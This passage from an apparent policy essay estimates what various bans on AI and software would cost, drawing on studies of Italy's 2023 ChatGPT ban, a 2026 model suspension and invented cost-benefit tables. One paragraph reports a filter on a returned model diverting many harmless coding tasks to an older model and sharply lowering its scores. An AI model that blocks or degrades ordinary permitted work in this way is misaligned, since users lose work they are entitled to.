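The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. It applies to any programming language powerful enough for general computing, including those used to write payroll software, which companies run every day without solving the halting problem. The failures of 2026 had more ordinary causes, namely unknown software flaws, a misunderstanding between two companies, and a connection left open on purpose.

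The proof limits what a law can reasonably require. No developer could supply a test that correctly sorts every possible program into harmful and harmless, so a regulator has to ask for evidence about a particular system behind a particular barrier.

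## What each rule would cost

Somebody has to pay for tests when a regulator requires evidence about a barrier, and users must do without any system the regulator forbids. How much a rule costs depends mostly on whether it covers only systems that learn while in use or fixed software as well.

### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a bakery has an oven controller, a payroll program, a website for orders, and a forecasting system that adjusts itself each evening to the day's sales. A ban on all software would reduce the bakery's output, because customers could no longer order online. The bakery would also have to pay for replacements, such as a clerk to work out the wages, and for compliance, such as an inspection to prove that no computer was still running. Over the years, it would miss improvements it might have adopted. If the oven controller cuts off the gas when the flame goes out, the bakery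 would lose that safety function too.

A ban on combining learning with any other property would affect only the forecasting system, and only if sales figures count as sensor input or the system has an outside link. The bakery could comply by freezing the system and retraining it every few months, though it would throw away a few more loaves.

These costs overlap, so it is easy to count the same one twice. If the clerk gets the payroll done, her wages are a cost, but there is no lost output to add to them.

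The loss of safety functions is the easiest harm to overlook, because nobody sells them separately. A car's airbag depends on a sensor, a small fixed program and a device that inflates the bag, so a ban on combining sensors with actuators would cover airbags. A ban on external connections could stop computers from receiving security fixes. Supporters of either rule should subtract the harm it would cause from the harm it would prevent.

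### What software is worth

Estimates of software's share of the economy vary with the definition. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the US information sector at 5.6% of GDP in the last quarter of 2025. ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026) puts the "digital economy", which includes advertising, online shopping and broadband, at $4.9 trillion, or 18% of GDP.

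Spending on software is a narrower measure. The quarterly figures in FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026) average about $755 billion for 2025, and FRED's *Government Gross Investment* (2026) adds $133.5 billion. Together, they put software investment in the United States at roughly $890 billion in one year. The software may be worth far more to its users than buyers and makers spent on it.

None of these totals measures the loss from a partial ban, because people switch to the next best thing. For example, a shop's stock program might save 200 hours of work a year compared with paper records, while a spreadsheet would save 150. If the government bans only the stock program, the shop moves to the spreadsheet and loses 50 hours. If it bans only the spreadsheet, the shop loses nothing. If it bans both, the shop loses all 200 hours, four times the sum of the two separate losses. A ban that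 reaches ordinary programs causes such large losses because it removes the substitutes that limit the harm from narrower bans. It would also stop work outside the software industry that depends on software, such as card payments in a butcher's shop.

In the best-known valuation of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in 2024 what it would cost to replace the packages that companies use. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, rewriting each package once would cost $4.15 billion, but the total would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a package had to develop it separately. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure.

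In practice, one company would rewrite a lost package and sell it to the others, so the cost of replacing lost packages should be much closer to the smaller figure than to the larger. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, calls the valuation fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts, and notes that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. A more basic problem is that both figures assume companies are free to rebuild what they lost, which a ban on software would also forbid. The cost of a ban would be the cost of working without the software.

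### Italy without ChatGPT

Some direct evidence about frozen models comes from Italy. OpenAI cut off users there on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and restored the service on 28 April. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, and neighbouring countries kept their access, so researchers could compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same weeks. For example, if output fell by 8% in Italy and 2% in France, they would attribute 6 percentage points of the fall to the ban.

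Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (April 2023) that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. They have since replaced that draft, but the old result still circulates. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) cites it as evidence that the ban caused a significant drop in coding productivity.

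The replacement, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after. On an average day, about 23% of users recorded some output, and the ban had no significant overall effect on that share. But Italian users' daily chance of closing an "issue", which is a bug report or a request for a change, fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.42%.

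Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record output in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, but the gain shrank within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been losing time to faulty answers they could not recognise, though they also consider that ChatGPT may have distracted them.

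Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4%, and less experienced developers had gained the most from using it. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, which is a small piece of evidence for slower innovation. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

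Bonabi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the earlier study's window was too short, since programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks. The studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted activities per week. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and found broadly the same pattern.

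Taken at face value, a 6.4% loss over four weeks is about 1.3 working days per developer. The loss is in recorded activity, mostly saved changes to code, and a developer can save the same work as one change or as ten. Neither study shows how many products were delayed or never finished.

### Share prices and workarounds

The stock market's reaction looks much larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the Italian companies with the most work that ChatGPT could do or assist with underperformed by about 9%, and the effect was larger for smaller and newer companies. Their shares did not rebound notably in the two months after the service returned.

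Losing a chatbot for one month can hardly have directly destroyed 9% of a company's value. If investors price a company at 15 years' profits (an invented but ordinary figure), losing an entire month's profit would reduce its value by 1/180, or about 0.6%. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have feared longer restrictions. The 9% is also a relative figure. They found no significant change in the Italian market's total value, although they warn that this is hard to measure. Some of the exposed companies' losses may therefore have been gains for others.

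Their peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts of the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which makes shares more expensive to trade. The abstract does not mention the 9% result. Mirova's *AI cybersecurity and digital ethics Valuation and portfolio optimisation*, which summarises the earlier version, reports a 29.0% fall in forecast frequency, far more than the fall in coding activity. Analysts may have depended on ChatGPT more than programmers did, or had fewer ways around the ban.

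Users had ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's address. Many companies forbid such tools on their own machines, so employees probably found the ban harder to avoid than independent programmers did. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, also kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues say it did not launch in Europe until July.

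The Italian studies measure the effect of losing one product among several for a month, while some people still had access to it. A ban on every frozen model would also remove Copilot, so developers could not use it as an alternative. Models have also changed since 2023, when developers typically copied answers out of a chat window. Agents now carry out whole tasks.

More recent gains can still be small. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave customer service staff an AI assistant. Staff identified the customer's problem 3.2 seconds (8.2%) faster and finished chats 5.7 seconds (1.1%) faster. Ratings improved slightly, but customers had to contact customer service again within three days about as often as before. Alibaba would lose little per conversation if it took the assistant away, though a few seconds add up over millions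 of conversations.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A second natural experiment seemed to occur in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government applied export controls to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on 1 July.

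No study of the suspension's effect on output or costs appears to have been published. One would be harder to carry out than in Italy, because everyone lost access at the same time and no neighbouring country can serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare teams that had relied on Fable 5 with teams that had not, but those teams probably differed in other ways. Users also had substitutes readily available. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which says that its other models were unaffected.

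The figures that did appear come from a group called BridgeMind, which reran its coding tests after Fable 5 returned with a new filter for sensitive requests, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, apparently because the filter passed many harmless tasks to an older model. Nobody has verified the result. If it is right, it measures the performance lost to an overcautious safeguard, which is a real burden of compliance, but not the loss from having no model.

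*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. That is true only if "general" means worldwide, since Italy's order had cut off access for a whole country three years earlier.

### What each limit forgoes

**External connections.** Most people reach chatbots over the internet, so a strict limit would take them away from everyone who cannot run a model on their own hardware. The Italian studies come closest to measuring that loss. For agents, the loss depends on the job. An agent that books travel would lose nearly all its value, but an isolated coding agent could still write and test programs while a person fetches libraries and publishes the result. As an invented example, if the coding agent saves ten hours of work a week and the person spends three hours fetching and publishing, the limit reduces the saving to seven hours.

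**Actuators.** A robot arm that cannot move is worth almost nothing, but a control system that can only advise may keep much of its value if an operator carries out its advice. At a hypothetical wage of £20 an hour, staffing one post around the clock costs £175,200 a year. A hospital using the system to save £15,000 of boiler fuel would not pay that. It would go back to an ordinary thermostat and lose only that saving, if the rule still allowed thermostats.

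Losing live sensors would limit robots least where their surroundings are already orderly. A factory robot can repeat one fixed movement behind a fence without sensing anything, though every part must arrive in the same position and the fence takes up floor space. A robot that picks mixed goods from a bin cannot work this way.

**On-line learning.** A factory whose robots learn from one another, as the phone-packaging robots did, would lose a great deal if they no longer could. Most of the other deployed systems with published results are commercial: Kuaishou's advertising, Lyft's matching of drivers with passengers, and Cursor's code suggestions. This is consistent with the common belief that most on-line learning takes place in such systems, but doesn't prove it. Nobody seems to have counted learning systems by industry, and a bank has good reason not to disclose how its fraud filter learns.

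The alternative to on-line learning is usually periodic retraining, so the loss depends on how often the system is retrained. Suppose a bank faces £100 million of attempted fraud a year, and its filter stops 90% of it when up to date. That share falls by 2 percentage points for each week without an update, because thieves find new methods. If the bank retrains every four weeks, the filter stops 86% on average, and the bank loses another £4 million a year. Weekly retraining reduces the extra loss to £1 million but requires 52 tests a year instead of 13. If each test costs £50,000, extra fraud and testing together cost £3.6 million a year with weekly retraining and £4.65 million with four-weekly retraining. These numbers are invented, but a real bank would also have to weigh fraud losses against the cost of testing.

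A company can also lose more from a rule than society does. For example, if an advertising system earns more by winning business from a rival platform, a ban that covers both platforms removes much of that gain without making the public poorer.

### A worked comparison

In money terms, a rule pays if:

(fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss from the disaster) > cost of the rule

Each rule's cost includes all four kinds from the bakery example. "AI software" has the same meaning as in the AI Act, so the first ban doesn't cover spreadsheets. Every number below is invented. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening this year.

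| Rule | Cost this year | Fall in probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all AI software | £500 billion | 0.80 points | £80 billion | −£420 billion |
| Ban learning plus any other property | £20 billion | 0.30 points | £30 billion | +£10 billion |
| Ban all four together | £1 billion | 0.05 points | £5 billion | +£4 billion |

The ban on learning plus any other property comes first, and the ban on all AI software comes last by a wide margin. If the loss is £100 trillion and the other inputs stay the same, the expected benefits are ten times as large. The three rules then come out ahead by £300 billion, £280 billion and £49 billion, and the most expensive rule becomes the best. The next table gives the best choice at every size of loss, with the other numbers unchanged.

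| Loss from the disaster | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below £2 trillion | No rule |
| £2 trillion to £7.6 trillion | Ban all four together |
| £7.6 trillion to £96 trillion | Ban learning plus any other property |
| Above £96 trillion | Ban all AI software |

People who expect human extinction and people who expect expensive accidents can therefore agree about every cost and still want different rules. Some would also refuse to put a price on extinction. If the loss has no upper limit, any rule that makes it even slightly less likely is worth its cost, and the calculation always favours the broadest ban that helps. A sceptic such as Mueller would instead dispute that the rules reduce the probability. If they don't, even the £1 billion rule is a waste, however large the loss.

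The result also depends heavily on how much of the danger comes from systems that learn. With the loss back at £10 trillion, the ban on learning plus any other property ranks below the ban on all four if it reduces the probability by less than 0.24 points, rather than the assumed 0.30. That difference is small, and nobody can measure the true figure. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to lower the estimate, since a rule on learning would probably not have covered it.

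Extending the ban to ordinary programs is much harder to justify. Suppose it raised the cost from £500 billion to £5 trillion and reduced the probability of disaster by another 0.05 percentage points, because a few dangerous systems are hidden behind ordinary software. The extra £4.5 trillion would be worth paying only if the disaster cost more than £9,000 trillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year.

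### When a rule is cheap because it catches little

The ban on systems with all four properties has the best ratio of benefit to cost in the first table, at five to one. Critics can reply that the ban costs little because few such systems exist, and that most of the danger comes from other systems. The ban would have covered none of the published cases of 2026.

Avoidance makes low costs even harder to interpret. A company can escape the rule by splitting its system or retraining it overnight. If every company did so, the cost might fall from £1 billion to £50 million, but the rule might then do almost nothing to reduce risk. An official who looked only at compliance costs would think the rule had become more efficient. It would be better to ask what the companies changed and whether the same accidents are still possible.

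Supporters reasonably answer that a rule disrupts least before people come to depend on what it forbids. Italy banned ChatGPT when it was already in wide use, and within days users were looking for ways round the ban. Few businesses yet depend on robots that sense, move, communicate and learn, so a government could restrict such robots now without closing anything down. The main loss would be future products, which no survey of present businesses can measure.

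### Competitive pressure

Companies often have a reason to adopt the properties that a rule would restrict. Suppose two courier firms each earn £10 million a year with delivery robots that do not learn in use. If one firm lets its robots learn, it delivers faster, takes customers from its rival and earns £13 million, while the rival earns £6 million. If both do, they cut prices to keep their customers and earn £9 million each.

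Each firm does better by learning whatever the other does. It gets £13 million instead of £10 million if the other doesn't learn, and £9 million instead of £6 million if the other does. But when both learn, each ends up with £1 million less than it had at the start. A rule that binds both firms would prevent that loss, so they might welcome it. Their customers might not, because they would lose the lower prices and faster deliveries. If customers gain more than £2 million from the competition, the rule costs them more than the two firms gain together, and society loses money overall.

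A rule costs a country more if it acts alone. A courier firm under a national ban on learning could lose business to a foreign rival whose robots still learn. Bertomeu and colleagues note that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that the country would fall behind the rest of Europe. The safety benefit may also shrink, because the work moves abroad with any danger it carries.

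Competition also makes a rule more expensive over time. Each improvement in on-line learning increases what a company gives up by obeying, which gives it more reason to lobby for exemptions or cheat. In the worked comparison, the ban on combining learning with any other property costs £20 billion and ranks first. If its cost rises above £26 billion, the ban on combining all four properties ranks higher. Above £30 billion, its cost exceeds its benefit unless the danger from learning systems has also grown. That danger may well have grown, since improvements that make a learning system more profitable can also make it more capable of harm.
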